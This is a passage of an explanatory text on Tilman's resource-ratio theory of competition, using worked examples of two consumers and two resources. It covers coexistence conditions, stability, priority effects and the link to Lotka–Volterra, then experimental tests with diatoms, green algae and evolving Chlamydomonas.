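Multiplying the second equation by 3 and subtracting the first removes NB and leaves an equation for NA. The same trick with the equations reversed gives NB:

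NA = [3·(S2 − 4) − (S1 − 4)]/8

NB = [3·(S1 − 4) − (S2 − 4)]/8

Neither population can be negative. NA is positive only if S2 − 4 is more than a third of S1 − 4, and NB is positive only if S2 − 4 is less than three times S1 − 4. Both requirements hold when S1 and S2 are above 4 and:

1/3 < (S2 − 4)/(S1 − 4) < 3

The fraction in the middle is the supply ratio, the slope of the line from the crossing point to the supply point. The limits on either side are the slopes of B's and A's consumption vectors. The supply points that satisfy the inequality form the coexistence region, a wedge with its tip at (4, 4). Cui and colleagues explain this shape geometrically. The combined consumption of two populations is the sum of their consumption vectors, which always points between them. If the vector from the crossing point to the supply point lies outside that range, no mixture of A and B can cancel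 it.

With a supply point of (12, 12), both differences are 8 and the equations give 2 of each consumer. The environment then supplies 2 units of each resource per day. A takes 0.5 units of resource 1 and 1.5 of resource 2, and B takes the rest. The habitat contains 4 consumers, whereas A or B alone would reach only 2.67.

With a supply point of (8, 20), A excludes B whichever arrives first. The differences are 4 and 16, so the supply ratio is 4, which is outside the range. The equations give 5.5 of A and −0.5 of B, so both resources could balance at (4, 4) only if B put resources back into the habitat. Instead, A grows to 5.33 and leaves the resources at (2.67, 4), where B shrinks by 0.07 per day, halving about every ten days. If B arrives first, it leaves the resources at (4, 18.67), where A grows by 0.32 per day.

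The table shows where the populations settle from several supply points.

| Supply point | Population of A | Population of B | Levels left (R1, R2) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | (3, 3) | Neither can survive |
| (3, 12) | 2 | 0 | (1, 6) | B could not survive even alone |
| (5, 20) | 4 | 0 | (1, 8) | A excludes B |
| (8, 20) | 5.33 | 0 | (2.67, 4) | A excludes B |
| (8, 14) | 3.25 | 0.25 | (4, 4) | Both persist |
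| (12, 12) | 2 | 2 | (4, 4) | Both persist |
| (20, 8) | 0 | 5.33 | (4, 2.67) | B excludes A |

Ecologists sometimes shorten Tilman's conditions in a way that doesn't fit the (8, 20) case. *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness*, for example, says his first rule requires each species to be limited by a different resource, although the paper tests whether the isoclines cross. In that case, resource 2 limits A and resource 1 limits B at (2.67, 4), yet A still excludes B. Tilman marks a separate area on his diagrams for this outcome. From (5, 20), by contrast, resource 1 limits both consumers, and A wins because it has the lower R* for that resource.

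Near the edge of the coexistence region, exclusion can be very slow. From (8, 16.5) the supply ratio is 3.125, just outside the coexistence range, and A eventually excludes B. But once A has settled, B's numbers halve only about every three months, so an experiment lasting a few weeks would probably record coexistence. van Opheusden and colleagues think this matters more in practice than ecologists usually acknowledge. In their simulations, communities often stayed near an unstable state for a long time before moving away, and they doubt that an observer could always tell such a state from a stable one.

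If the renewal rates differ, the supply ratio has to compare the rates at which the environment would supply the resources at the crossing point:

supply ratio = a2·(S2 − 4)/[a1·(S1 − 4)]

If resource 1 renews at only 0.05 per day, the ratio at (12, 12) is 5 instead of 1. A then excludes B from a habitat that would support both if the resources renewed equally fast.

### Why each consumer must take more of what limits it

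The balance equations cannot show whether a steady state would last. Suppose A and B swapped consumption vectors, so that each new A took 3 units of resource 1 and 1 of resource 2, and each new B took 1 and 3. From (12, 12), the equations would still give 2 A and 2 B at (4, 4), but the populations would respond differently to a disturbance.

Suppose A rises to 2.2 and B falls to 1.8. Because a equals m in this example, the amount of a resource left in the habitat is simply the supply level minus what the living consumers contain, once the habitat has had time to adjust. The disturbance therefore has these effects:

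| Amounts taken per new individual | Levels after the disturbance | Net growth of A, per day | Net growth of B, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes 1 and 3, B takes 3 and 1 | (4.4, 3.6) | −0.019 | +0.018 |
| A takes 3 and 1, B takes 1 and 3 | (3.6, 4.4) | +0.018 | −0.019 |

With the original vectors, the extra A individuals mainly use up resource 2, which limits A. A declines, B recovers, and the populations return to 2 each. With the swapped vectors, the extra A individuals mainly use up resource 1, which limits B. A's small lead then grows until B is gone.

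Tilman proves the general result with a linear stability analysis. Two populations and two resource levels can all change, so he works out how a small change in any one of them affects the rate of change of each. Near a steady state, a small disturbance is a mixture of patterns that grow or fade in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time. The steady state is stable if every λ is negative, or has a negative real part in the case of oscillations. The values of λ are the solutions of an equation of this form:

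λ⁴ + b1·λ³ + b2·λ² + b3·λ + b4 = 0

Most of the argument depends on b4. Let g1A be the amount by which A's growth rate rises for each extra unit of resource 1, and label the other effects on growth in the same way. Then:

b4 = mA·mB·NA·NB·G·Q

G = g1A·g2B − g2A·g1B

Q = q1A·q2B − q2A·q1B

Here mA and mB are the loss rates. G and Q are determinants, each a single number calculated from a two-by-two table. G compares how the two consumers respond to the resources, and Q compares how they consume them.

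If G and Q have opposite signs, b4 is negative. The left side of the equation for λ is then negative when λ is zero and positive when λ is large, because λ⁴ outgrows the other terms. It must therefore equal zero at some positive λ, which means that some disturbance grows. So a stable steady state requires G and Q to have the same sign.

G is negative if extra resource 2, relative to extra resource 1, helps A more than it helps B. Q is negative if A takes more of resource 2, relative to resource 1, than B does. When both are negative, each consumer takes relatively more of the resource that limits it more. The same is true when both are positive, with the resources exchanged. In the example, g2A and g1B are both 0.047 at the crossing point and the other two effects are zero. This makes G about −0.002, while Q is 1·1 − 3·3 = −8, so the steady state passes. Swapping the consumption vectors changes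 Q to +8, and the steady state fails.

Multiplying G by Q and rearranging shows why these two numbers belong together:

G·Q = (effect of A on A)·(effect of B on B) − (effect of A on B)·(effect of B on A)

Each effect is how much one more individual slows growth by using up resources. One more individual of A takes 3 units of the resource that limits A and 1 unit of the resource that limits B, so it slows A three times as much as B. Coexistence is stable when the product of the two consumers' effects on their own kind is greater than the product of their effects on each other.

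This condition is necessary, but Tilman could not show that it is always sufficient. The last of his stability criteria filled several pages, and to prove that it held, he had to assume that the amounts each consumer takes hardly change when resource levels change slightly. That is exactly true in the example, where the amounts are fixed.

Data from each species growing alone are enough to test this condition. *Pure competition of multiple species during mixed-substrate microbial growth* points out that extra resources help a species most in the direction perpendicular to its isocline.

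How often the condition fails depends partly on the type of resource. In Robert MacArthur's model of substitutable foods, each consumer grows on whatever it eats, and the steady state with both consumers is always stable. Cui and colleagues note that with essential resources it may not be stable, because what a consumer takes and what limits it can vary independently. Gibbs and colleagues find that a mismatch between the two can also destabilise communities of many species.

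For perfect substitutes, Tilman assumes that both consumption vectors point at the origin. The vectors then lie on top of each other, and the coexistence region shrinks to a line. Any difference in diet can widen the region again, for example if the foods grow in separate patches and the two consumers search for them differently.

The argument assumes a well-mixed habitat. *A graphical theory of competition on spatial resource gradients* (2011) examines an unmixed water column, where light and nutrients vary with depth, and reaches the opposite rule. There, the species coexist if each more strongly reduces the resource that limits it least. An ecologist who applied Tilman's rule to a still, layered lake could therefore predict the opposite of what happens.

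### When the first arrival wins

With the swapped consumption vectors and a supply point of (12, 12), A alone grows to 3.67 and leaves the resources at (1, 8.33). B needs 4 units of resource 1, so it would shrink by 0.17 per day at those levels. B alone leaves the resources at (8.33, 1), where A would shrink just as fast. Whichever consumer establishes first therefore excludes the other, which is called a priority effect.

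Grainger (2019) reports growing evidence that exclusion often depends on the order of arrival, although most research testing coexistence theory had focused on cases where the same species always wins. Zou and Rudolf, in *Bridging theory and experiments of priority effects*, separate two mechanisms that researchers often confuse. A species may have an advantage because it is common, as in this example, or the timing of its arrival may change the traits of individuals, an effect that resource-ratio theory does not represent.

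Being more numerous at the start is not always enough to win. Van Opheusden and colleagues simulated two consumers whose consumption vectors were the reverse of what coexistence requires. One consumer won when it started with five times as many individuals as the other, but lost when it started with three times as many and the starting amounts of the two resources were also different.

Order of arrival matters only for supply points between the extended consumption vectors. With the vectors still swapped and a supply point of (8, 20), A alone reduces the resources to (1, 17.67) and keeps B out. B alone reduces them to (4, 8), where A grows by 0.15 per day, so A wins even if it arrives second. The balance equations give −0.5 of A and 5.5 of B in this case. The negative population shows only that the two consumers cannot hold steady together, and does not mean that B wins. To find the winner,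 an ecologist has to check whether each consumer can invade when the other is already established.

Two species that exclude each other locally can both persist in a region if its habitats differ in supply ratio. Wittmann and Fukami (2018) describe a model by Shurin and colleagues in which patches of habitat differ in their relative supply of two essential resources. Priority effects occur in patches with a fairly balanced supply. In the example, whichever consumer arrived first would win in patches at (12, 12), but A would always win at (8, 20) and B at (20, 8). Colonists from the unbalanced patches could keep arriving in the balanced ones, so chance losses there would not eliminate either species from the region.

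Checking for invasion can miss some cases of coexistence. Two consumers are sure to coexist if each can invade when the other is established, but Cui and colleagues warn that they may also coexist when one of them cannot. A consumer that fails to invade when rare might succeed if it arrived in larger numbers. In the model of spatial gradients, for example, one species can invade and coexist with the other, but the second cannot invade if the first is already there.

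### The four cases and the Lotka–Volterra equations

If the isoclines cross at most once, Tilman finds four possible cases and matches each to one of the four outcomes of the Lotka–Volterra equations. In the table, A is consumer 1 and B is consumer 2.

| Isoclines and consumption | Outcome | Lotka–Volterra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A's isocline lies inside B's | A excludes B | α < K1/K2 and β > K2/K1 |
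| B's isocline lies inside A's | B excludes A | α > K1/K2 and β < K2/K1 |
| They cross, and each consumer takes relatively more of what limits it | Both persist from supply points in the coexistence region | α < K1/K2 and β < K2/K1 |
| They cross, and each consumer takes relatively less of what limits it | Priority effect from supply points between the extended vectors | α > K1/K2 and β > K2/K1 |

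The match is closer than the table suggests, because the Lotka–Volterra coefficients can be calculated from the resources. With the original consumption vectors, A holds steady when resource 2 is at 4, so S2 − 3·NA − NB = 4. Rearranging gives:

NA + (1/3)·NB = (S2 − 4)/3

In the Lotka–Volterra equations, A holds steady when NA + α·NB = K1. A therefore has a carrying capacity of K1 = (S2 − 4)/3, and α = 1/3. Similarly, B has a carrying capacity of K2 = (S1 − 4)/3, and β = 1/3. The two coexist when K1/K2 lies between α and 1/β. Here K1/K2 is the supply ratio, (S2 − 4)/(S1 − 4), so coexistence requires a supply ratio between 1/3 and 3, the same condition that the resource model gives.

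A change in supply can move the same pair of consumers from one Lotka–Volterra case to another, because it changes their carrying capacities but not α or β. At a supply of (12, 12), both carrying capacities are 2.67 and the consumers coexist. At (8, 20), the carrying capacities are 5.33 for A and 1.33 for B, and A excludes B.

Ke and Letten (2018), in *Coexistence theory and the frequency-dependence of priority effects*, carry out a similar translation for substitutable resources, using a method from *Linking modern coexistence theory and contemporary niche theory*. They then summarise competition with two numbers, niche overlap and the fitness ratio. Niche overlap, which equals √(α·β) in the notation used here, measures how strongly the consumers limit each other compared with themselves. The fitness ratio measures how large an advantage one has over the other. The consumers coexist if the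 overlap is below 1 and the fitness ratio lies between the overlap and its reciprocal. For A and B the overlap is one third, so either can have up to a threefold advantage without excluding the other. At (8, 20) A's advantage is fourfold, so A excludes B.

In Ke and Letten's example, each of two species gets twice as much from a unit of its preferred food as from a unit of the other. If each species takes 4 units of its preferred food for every 2 of the other, their formula gives an overlap of 0.80. If those amounts are 3.45 and 2.84, the overlap rises to 0.94, and the species can coexist only if they differ little in fitness. If each species takes more of its competitor's preferred food than of its own, 3.55 units against 2.72, the overlap is 1.09 and they can't coexist. One species then always wins at a supply point of (0.3, 0.38), but at (0.248, 0.245) the winner is whichever species arrives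 first.

The translation works only near the crossing point. With the swapped vectors, the same algebra gives α = 3 and correctly predicts a priority effect at (12, 12). But it gives A a carrying capacity of 8, whereas A alone stops growing at 3.67 because it runs short of resource 1 first. So the coefficients can depend on which consumers are present when an ecologist measures them.

### Excluding a competitor by taking more than one needs

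A consumer can drive out a competitor without becoming better at growing. Suppose each new B takes 4 units of resource 2 instead of 1, and the extra 3 units don't help B grow. B's isocline doesn't move, but the slope of its consumption vector rises from 1/3 to 4/3. The coexistence region now covers only supply ratios between 4/3 and 3, and (12, 12) is outside it.

B alone still grows to 2.67, because resource 1 still limits it. It now leaves the resources at (4, 1.33) instead of (4, 9.33), and at those levels A shrinks by 0.15 per day. B can invade a population of A as easily as before. So B excludes A, and B's population rises from 2 to 2.67. Taking 2 units would have cut A's population from 2 to 1.14 without excluding it.

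Tilman calls this hoarding or luxury consumption and suggests that it may be an important competitive strategy. Ecologists had usually treated hoarding as interference, meaning direct harm to a competitor, but he points out that a resource model can include it. His diagram shows a more extreme case, in which a consumer takes so much of its competitor's limiting resource that the vectors change places and the crossing point becomes unstable. B would have to take more than 9 units of resource 2 per new individual for this to happen. If it took 12 units, resource 2 would limit B itself, and from (12, 12) its population would reach only 0.92.

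This disadvantage disappears if the consumer has no use for the resource it is depleting. C uses only resource 1 and D uses only resource 2, each with an R* of 1. If each new individual takes 1 unit of its own resource, the consumption vectors are parallel to the axes. The coexistence region then includes every supply point at which both resources are above 1, and no imbalance in supply can make one consumer exclude the other. With a supply point of (12, 12), each reaches a population of 11.

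Even when two consumers have completely separate needs, one can harm the other by consuming the resource it needs. Suppose that each new C also uses half a unit of resource 2, which does not help it grow. Starting from (12, 12), D's population falls from 11 to 5.5. Starting from (12, 6), C's 11 individuals reduce resource 2 to 0.5 and D dies out, while C's population is the same as it would have been otherwise.

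### Why two resources support at most two consumers

Levin's limit follows from how isoclines meet. Two isoclines can cross at a point, and the habitat's resource levels can settle there. For a third consumer to persist as well, its isocline would have to pass through the same point, so two resource levels would have to satisfy three equations. Blumenthal and Mehta point out that this could happen only with fine-tuning, and even then a slight change in one consumer's losses would move its isocline away.

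Suppose consumer E arrives in the habitat at (12, 12), where A and B have settled at populations of 2 each. If E needs 5 units of each resource, it cannot grow on the (4, 4) that A and B leave, and it dies out. If E needs only 2.5 units of each, it can grow there. If each new E takes 2 units of each resource, E increases until it has reduced both resources to 2.5, at a population of 4.75. A cannot survive on 2.5 units of resource 2, and B cannot survive on 2.5 units of resource 1, so both die out and only E remains.

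E doesn't exclude the others everywhere. From (8, 16) it coexists with A, and from (16, 8) it coexists with B, so a lake with varied conditions could contain all three. Tilman extends this to any number of consumers of two essential resources, provided that their ranking as competitors for one resource is the reverse of their ranking for the other. Each neighbouring pair in the ranking then has its own coexistence region. For switching resources, he finds that no more than two consumers that switch perfectly between two foods can persist, however patchy the habitat, although a third that eats both in a different way may be able to join them.

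Natural communities often exceed the limit. Altieri gives the example of plankton, many species of which live together on what appear to be very few resources. The ecologist G. E. Hutchinson named this puzzle the paradox of the plankton in 1961. It does not refute the algebra, which concerns steady populations in a uniform habitat with a known number of limiting factors, but it does show that counting a lake's obvious resources is a poor way to predict how many species live there.

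## Tests of the two-resource predictions

In 1980 Tilman knew of few competition studies that could be analysed with his diagrams. A proper test takes a lot of work because the ecologist has to measure each species alone and then grow the two together at several supply points. Tilman had already done this for two diatoms.

### Two diatoms on phosphate and silicate

*Resource Competition between Plankton Algae* (Tilman, 1977) describes 76 long-term experiments with the freshwater diatoms *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*, which both need phosphate and silicate. *Asterionella* won when phosphate limited both species, and *Cyclotella* won when silicate limited both. They coexisted when each was limited by a different resource.

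In 1980 he plotted experiments from this study on a diagram with phosphate on the horizontal axis and silicate on the vertical axis. The loss rate was 0.25 per day, the same as for A and B, which was about 30 percent of either diatom's maximum growth rate. The isoclines crossed at 0.2 µM (micromoles per litre) of phosphate and 1.9 µM of silicate. The consumption vectors had slopes of 87 for *Asterionella* and 6.2 for *Cyclotella*, meaning that *Asterionella* took up 87 units of silicate for each unit of phosphate.

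At the crossing point, silicate limits *Asterionella* and phosphate limits *Cyclotella*. *Asterionella* also takes relatively more silicate, so the pair meets the consumption condition. Writing P and Si for the supply levels of phosphate and silicate, both species should persist if:

6.2 < (Si − 1.9)/(P − 0.2) < 87

The upper limit is 14 times the lower one, compared with nine times for A and B.

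In one experiment, Tilman supplied 9.8 µM of phosphate and 15 µM of silicate. The supply ratio is then 13.1/9.6, or about 1.4, which is well below 6.2. *Cyclotella* should therefore exclude *Asterionella*, and it did.

Checking whether each species could invade gives the same answer. *Asterionella* alone would reduce silicate from 15 to 1.9 µM, using only 13.1/87 = 0.15 µM of phosphate. *Cyclotella* can grow on less silicate than that, and almost all the phosphate would remain, so it could invade. *Cyclotella* alone would have used only about 2.1 µM of phosphate by the time silicate fell to 1.9 µM. It would keep growing and reduce silicate below the level *Asterionella* needs, so *Asterionella* could not invade.

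The table shows what the same calculation gives for other phosphate supplies, with silicate still at 15 µM.

| Phosphate supplied (µM) | Supply ratio | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 131 | *Asterionella* excludes *Cyclotella* |
| 1 | 16 | Both persist |
| 2 | 7.3 | Both persist |
| 9.8 | 1.4 | *Cyclotella* excludes *Asterionella* |

The coexistence region lies between about 0.35 and 2.3 µM of phosphate. The experiment, at 9.8 µM, was so far outside it that any slope above 1.4 for *Cyclotella* would have led to the same prediction. It was therefore an easy test of the consumption measurements. Supply points closer to the boundaries test them more strictly, and Tilman's diagram includes several experiments in which both species persisted. He reports close overall agreement between predictions and results.

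Algae can store nutrients, so their growth may depend on the nutrients inside the cell rather than the concentration in the water. Tilman also tried a model that included these stores, and its predictions were similar to the Monod model's.

He then used the Monod model to predict the relative abundance of the two species in Lake Michigan, where the ratio of silicate to phosphate varies from place to place. He had to assume that both species had the same loss rate and that the measured nutrient levels were close to steady state. The model explained almost 75 percent of the variance, which is impressive given those assumptions, but the result is a correlation, and other conditions may have changed along with the nutrients.

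### Coexistence between near equals

In *Tests of Resource Competition Theory Using Four Species of Lake Michigan Algae*, Tilman (1981) extended the work to every pairing of four diatoms. He first grew each species alone to measure its requirements. *Asterionella* and *Fragilaria* had identical silicate requirements, lower than those of *Synedra* and *Tabellaria*. All four needed similar amounts of phosphate, although *Synedra* needed significantly less than *Tabellaria*.

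| Pair | Result across silicate-to-phosphate ratios |
|---|---|
| *Tabellaria* with any of the other three | *Tabellaria* lost at every ratio |
| *Asterionella* and *Synedra* | Both persisted at intermediate ratios |
| *Fragilaria* and *Synedra* | Both persisted at intermediate ratios |
| *Asterionella* and *Fragilaria* | Both persisted at every ratio |

Tilman writes that the results "often agreed" with his predictions, a more cautious verdict than he gave for the first pair. The theory predicted *Tabellaria*'s defeats. The last pair, *Asterionella* and *Fragilaria*, seem to have persisted together because neither had a measurable advantage, which is a different kind of coexistence from the one his three conditions describe. If two consumers are equal, nothing restores their proportions after a disturbance, and chance will eventually eliminate one of them. An experiment that starts from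 only one mixture can't easily distinguish this from stable coexistence.

In *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* (2019), Burson, Stomp and colleagues put plankton from the North Sea into two chemostats, one short of nitrogen and the other short of phosphorus. They then isolated the two species that became most abundant and measured their requirements. The cyanobacterium *Cyanobium* reduced nitrogen to 4.85 µM, compared with 5.43 µM for the alga *Nannochloropsis*. Their break-even levels for phosphorus were almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.22 µM.

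*Cyanobium* won when nitrogen was short, as its lower R* implied. When phosphorus was short, *Cyanobium* and *Nannochloropsis* both persisted, whichever one started with 50 times the volume of the other. Their proportions did not show the random drift expected of equal competitors. Burson and colleagues concluded that the two species coexisted stably because they used different colours of light, a resource that a diagram of nitrogen and phosphorus would leave out. They ran each chemostat only once, though they argue that such experiments are highly repeatable.

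### A review of 1,333 papers

In a 2005 review of twenty years' use of the theory, Miller and colleagues went through 1,333 papers that cited Tilman's 1980 article or his 1982 book and found only 26 with well-designed tests of his predictions. About 75 percent of the 42 tests in these papers supported the theory. Miller, Burns and colleagues (2007) explain in *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis* that most of the tests took place in laboratories or small artificial habitats and used algae or other primary producers from fresh water.

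In 13 of 16 tests, changing the ratio of two resources changed which species was dominant. This is good evidence that species differ in what they need, but much weaker evidence about their consumption. In the example, A wins at (8, 20) and B wins at (20, 8) even if they swap consumption vectors. An ecologist who tried only those two supply points would confirm the prediction about ratios without learning whether A and B can coexist at (12, 12) or the first arrival wins.

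Miller and colleagues concluded that ecologists had too few tests of many of the predictions to generalise, especially those about supply and consumption rates. In the theory, those rates determine whether crossing isoclines lead to coexistence or a priority effect.

A published objection to the review addressed a different point, the R* rule. Miller and colleagues had counted eight papers that supported the rule and five that did not. Wilson, Spijkerman and Huisman (2007), in _Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R* Concept?_, reassessed the 13 papers and judged that 12 supported the rule and the other had not met the conditions for a proper test. They also cited many other experiments with bacteria, algae and zooplankton that agree with the rule. If each paper contributed one test, their reassessment would raise the review's overall support from about 75 percent to between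 85 and 88 percent.

Miller and colleagues replied that they too had found mostly favourable results, and repeated that there was little evidence on supply and consumption. The two groups were arguing mainly about competition for one resource, so counting more R* tests doesn't add to that evidence. Clark and colleagues still describe the support as strong, but say it comes mostly from select grassland and phytoplankton systems, where the experiments are practical.

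### Predicting 960 communities

In *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness*, Zhijie Zhang and Lutz Becks (2025) measured both requirements and consumption for 12 species of freshwater green algae. They grew each species alone for four days at 12 concentrations each of nitrate, ammonium and phosphorus, with two replicates, for a total of 864 cultures.

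They worked out consumption from how growth slowed. If a culture that started with 10 µM of nitrate later grew only as fast as a new culture with none, the algae must have used up the 10 µM. Separate measurements of nitrate and phosphorus confirmed that this method worked.

Zhang and Becks then let mixtures of two, three, four or six species compete for 12 days. Some communities competed for nitrate and phosphorus, which are essential resources, and others for nitrate and ammonium, which are substitutable. They tested 40 species combinations in 12 nutrient mixtures, again with two replicates, for a total of 960 communities. The model used the law of the minimum for the essential pair and added the two growth rates for the substitutable pair.

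They scored each prediction by taking the smaller of the predicted and observed shares for each species and adding these up. If the model predicted shares of 70 and 30 percent and the observed shares were 50 and 50, the score would be 50 + 30 = 80 percent. The model's average score was 83.4 percent. As a baseline, they shuffled the observed shares at random among the species in each community, which scored 53.5 percent. For two species, shuffling does exactly as well on average as predicting equal shares, so the baseline isn't absurdly weak.

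The model was not significantly less accurate in the eight new nutrient mixtures than in the four with single-species data. It was less accurate for six species than for two, but its average accuracy stayed above 74 percent for every number of species. Zhang and Becks suggest that some of the larger communities had more than one possible stable state, and that adding fresh medium every two days may have pushed them from one state to another.

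This approach also needs fewer experiments than fitting Lotka–Volterra coefficients. Growing every possible combination of 12 species would take 4,095 communities, although ecologists have found shortcuts. Zhang and Becks only needed to grow each species alone, at a range of nutrient levels, to make their predictions.

### How many pairs meet the conditions

Twelve species make 66 possible pairs. Zhang and Becks used the single-species measurements to calculate how many had crossing isoclines, and how many of those also met the consumption condition. These are predictions about which pairs could coexist at a suitable supply point, not observations of coexistence.

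| | Essential resources | Substitutable resources |
|---|---|---|
| Isoclines cross | 20 of 66 pairs | 25 of 66 pairs |
| Isoclines cross and consumption condition met | 8 of 66 pairs | 15 of 66 pairs |
| Crossing pairs that meet the consumption condition | 40% | 60% |
| The same percentage in simulations | 20.5% | 79.5% |

On essential resources, different resources would limit the two species in 20 pairs, but in 12 of these, each species took relatively less of the resource that limited it. According to Tilman's theory, a balanced supply would produce a priority effect in those 12 pairs. So in most of these 20 pairs, having different limiting resources was not enough for stable coexistence. The totals of 12 and 23 percent for the two types of resource are similar to the 15 to 34 percent that earlier studies of various organisms found with Lotka–Volterra methods.

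Zhang and Becks attribute the difference between the resource types to the link between consumption and growth. A species usually grows faster on a resource it takes up faster. Suppose two resources are equally concentrated, uptake is proportional to concentration, and a unit of either supports the same amount of growth. A cell takes up enough of resource 1 to support growth of 0.6 per day and enough of resource 2 to support growth of 0.2 per day.

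If the resources are substitutable, the cell grows at 0.8 per day. Adding a little of resource 1 speeds up growth three times as much as adding the same amount of resource 2. Resource 1 therefore limits the cell more, and the cell also takes more of it. If the resources are essential, the cell grows at only 0.2 per day, and resource 2 limits it, though the cell takes less of resource 2 than of resource 1.

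If a second species with the opposite preferences joins the first and the resources are substitutable, each species mostly uses up the resource that limits its own growth, which favours coexistence. When the resources are essential, each mostly uses up the one that limits the other species, and whichever is established first can keep the other out.

The measured difference of 60 against 40 percent is not strong evidence by itself, because it comes from 25 and 20 pairs of the same 12 species, and chance could easily produce a gap that large. Most of the support comes from 999 simulations, each with 12 species whose traits Zhang and Becks drew at random. About half of the simulated pairs had crossing isoclines for either type of resource, but among those pairs the consumption condition held almost four times as often for substitutable resources.

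Those simulations leave out Tilman's assumption that a consumer takes essential resources in the proportion it needs. If that proportion is also the ratio of its two break-even levels, every pair whose isoclines cross will meet the consumption condition. For example, if the isoclines of A and B cross and resource 2 limits A at that point, A needs more of resource 2, relative to resource 1, than B does. If A consumes in proportion to its needs, it will also take relatively more of resource 2.

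*Asterionella* and *Cyclotella* meet the condition, but 12 of the 20 green-algae pairs do not. The green-algae results count against using break-even levels to predict consumption, which is the step van Opheusden and colleagues objected to. An ecologist who measures only what two species need may therefore predict coexistence when whichever species arrives first would exclude the other.

The first condition, that two species have different limiting resources, is easier to meet when more species are present, because only one suitable pair is needed. Zhang and Becks calculate that the probability of at least one such pair among S species is (S − 1)/S, which rises from one half for two species to five sixths for six. Whether such a pair coexists depends mainly on consumption.

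### The limits of a 12-day experiment

From day four, Zhang and Becks replaced a third of each culture with fresh medium every two days. A species that stopped dividing on day four, with no other losses, would still have about a fifth of its cells after four replacements. A species on its way to extinction could therefore easily still be present on day 12. The North Sea species that lost in Burson and colleagues' nitrogen-limited chemostat took between 20 and 60 days to be displaced, at a loss rate of 0.15 per day.

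Zhang and Becks acknowledge that the experiment was too short to show how every community would end. The score of 83.4 percent means that the model predicted the algae's shares well from day four to day 12, not that 83.4 percent of its predictions about coexistence were right. Zhang and Becks also grew only 16 of the table's 66 pairs as two-species communities.

They compared Shannon diversity, which is higher when a community contains more species in more equal numbers, instead of counting survivors. Communities that started with more species ended with higher diversity, and the increase was greater on substitutable resources. But the type of resource made less difference than in the simulations, especially when there were few species.

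Part of the reason may be that some species on essential resources were nearly equal competitors and would have taken a long time to exclude each other. Real species also have linked traits, such as cell size, which affects both growth and consumption. The nutrients were also less simple than the model assumed. Algae can store phosphorus and keep growing after the water runs short of it. Because nitrate takes more energy to process, they may also use ammonium first, in which case the two are not perfect substitutes.

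## How evolution, variable supply and dependence alter the outcome

Tilman's conditions apply to consumers that do not change, in a well-mixed habitat with a steady supply of resources. But a population short of a resource can evolve to need less of it, and algae can do so within months.

Bernhardt, Kratina and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources*, kept the single-celled green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* in chemostats for about 285 generations. They began with five populations, four of them each grown from a single cell, and put each into seven environments. One was a balanced medium, three were short of nitrogen, phosphorus or light, one was salty, one was medium in which seven other species of algae had already grown, and the last was used medium with added salt. Contamination ended 3 of the 35 lines. They then grew ancestors and descendants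 under the same conditions and calculated each population's R* from its Monod curve.

| Shortage during evolution | R* for the scarce resource fell | No clear change | R* rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus | 5 populations, by 43–85% | 0 | 0 |
| Nitrogen | 2 populations, by 14% and 34% | 2 | 1 population, by 47% |
| Light | 0 | 3 | 2 populations, by 12% and 28% |

Bernhardt and colleagues found that improvements in using different resources either occurred together or were unrelated, although ecologists often assume that a consumer can get better at using one resource only by getting worse at using another. One reason may be that the same cell machinery handles several resources, so making it more efficient reduces the need for all of them. The populations may also have been too far from their best possible performance to face such a trade-off yet. They did face a different trade-off, as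 populations with a lower R* for a resource tended to have a lower maximum growth rate.

An improvement without a trade-off can end coexistence. Suppose A's requirement for resource 2 halves, from 4 to 2. The crossing point moves to (4, 2), and at a supply point of (12, 12) A's population rises from 2 to 2.75 while B's falls from 2 to 1.75. If the requirement instead falls by 85 percent, to 0.6, A needs less of both resources than B does and excludes it everywhere. If B's requirement for resource 1 then falls by the same percentage, the isoclines cross again, at (1, 1), but now resource 1 limits A and resource 2 limits B. If their consumption has not changed, each consumes relatively less of the resource that limits it, and at (12, 12) whichever is established first wins.

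Consumption also evolved in the experiment. All the populations kept short of nitrogen ended up with more nitrogen relative to phosphorus in their cells, and four of the five kept short of phosphorus changed in the opposite direction. Taking relatively more of the scarce resource is what the consumption condition requires. Bernhardt and colleagues put the measured requirements and consumption into Tilman's conditions for nitrogen and phosphorus, with these results:

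| Predicted outcome | Ancestors (10 pairs) | After evolution (698 pairs) | After evolution in the same environment (59 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both persist | 10% | 27.9% | 32.2% |
| Priority effect | 40% | 19.9% | 20.3% |
| One always excludes the other | 50% | 52.2% | 47.5% |

The share of exclusions hardly changed, but stable coexistence became more common and priority effects became less common. This is weak evidence that evolution favours coexistence, because there were only ten ancestral pairs, the later pairs reuse the same few dozen populations, and Bernhardt and colleagues did not grow any of these pairs together. They expected populations from different environments to coexist more often than populations from the same environment, but found no such difference.

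*Eco-evolutionary dynamics between multiple competitors reduce phytoplankton coexistence* (2025) reports an experiment that suggests the opposite. It compared communities assembled from algae that had evolved alone with communities assembled from algae that had evolved alongside several competitors. The same species, *Amphidinium*, dominated both, but more strongly when the algae had evolved with competitors. Evolution had widened the gap between strong and weak competitors without increasing the differences in how they used resources.

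### Why competitors diverge or converge

Biologists usually expect competition to make species less alike. If a competitor eats most of the large seeds in a habitat, birds that can live on small seeds will leave more offspring. Birds can make this shift because small seeds can replace large ones. But a consumer of essential resources can't do without the one its competitor has made scarce, so selection favours individuals that need less of it.

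A and B show why this makes competitors more alike. At the crossing point, (4, 4), resource 2 limits A. A variant of A with requirements of 2 and 3, instead of 1 and 4, would grow there by about 0.06 per day while ordinary A held steady. For the same reason, variants of B that need less of resource 1 would outgrow ordinary B. If this continued until both consumers needed 2.5 units of each resource, their isoclines would coincide and neither would have an advantage.

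Vasseur and Fox (2009), in *Adaptive dynamics of resource use traits under resource competition*, compared the traits that consumers evolve alone with those they evolve together. In their model, competitors for essential resources always converged. When resources could partly replace each other, competitors converged only if a mixed diet brought a relatively large benefit. Their populations could also come close to extinction while converging.

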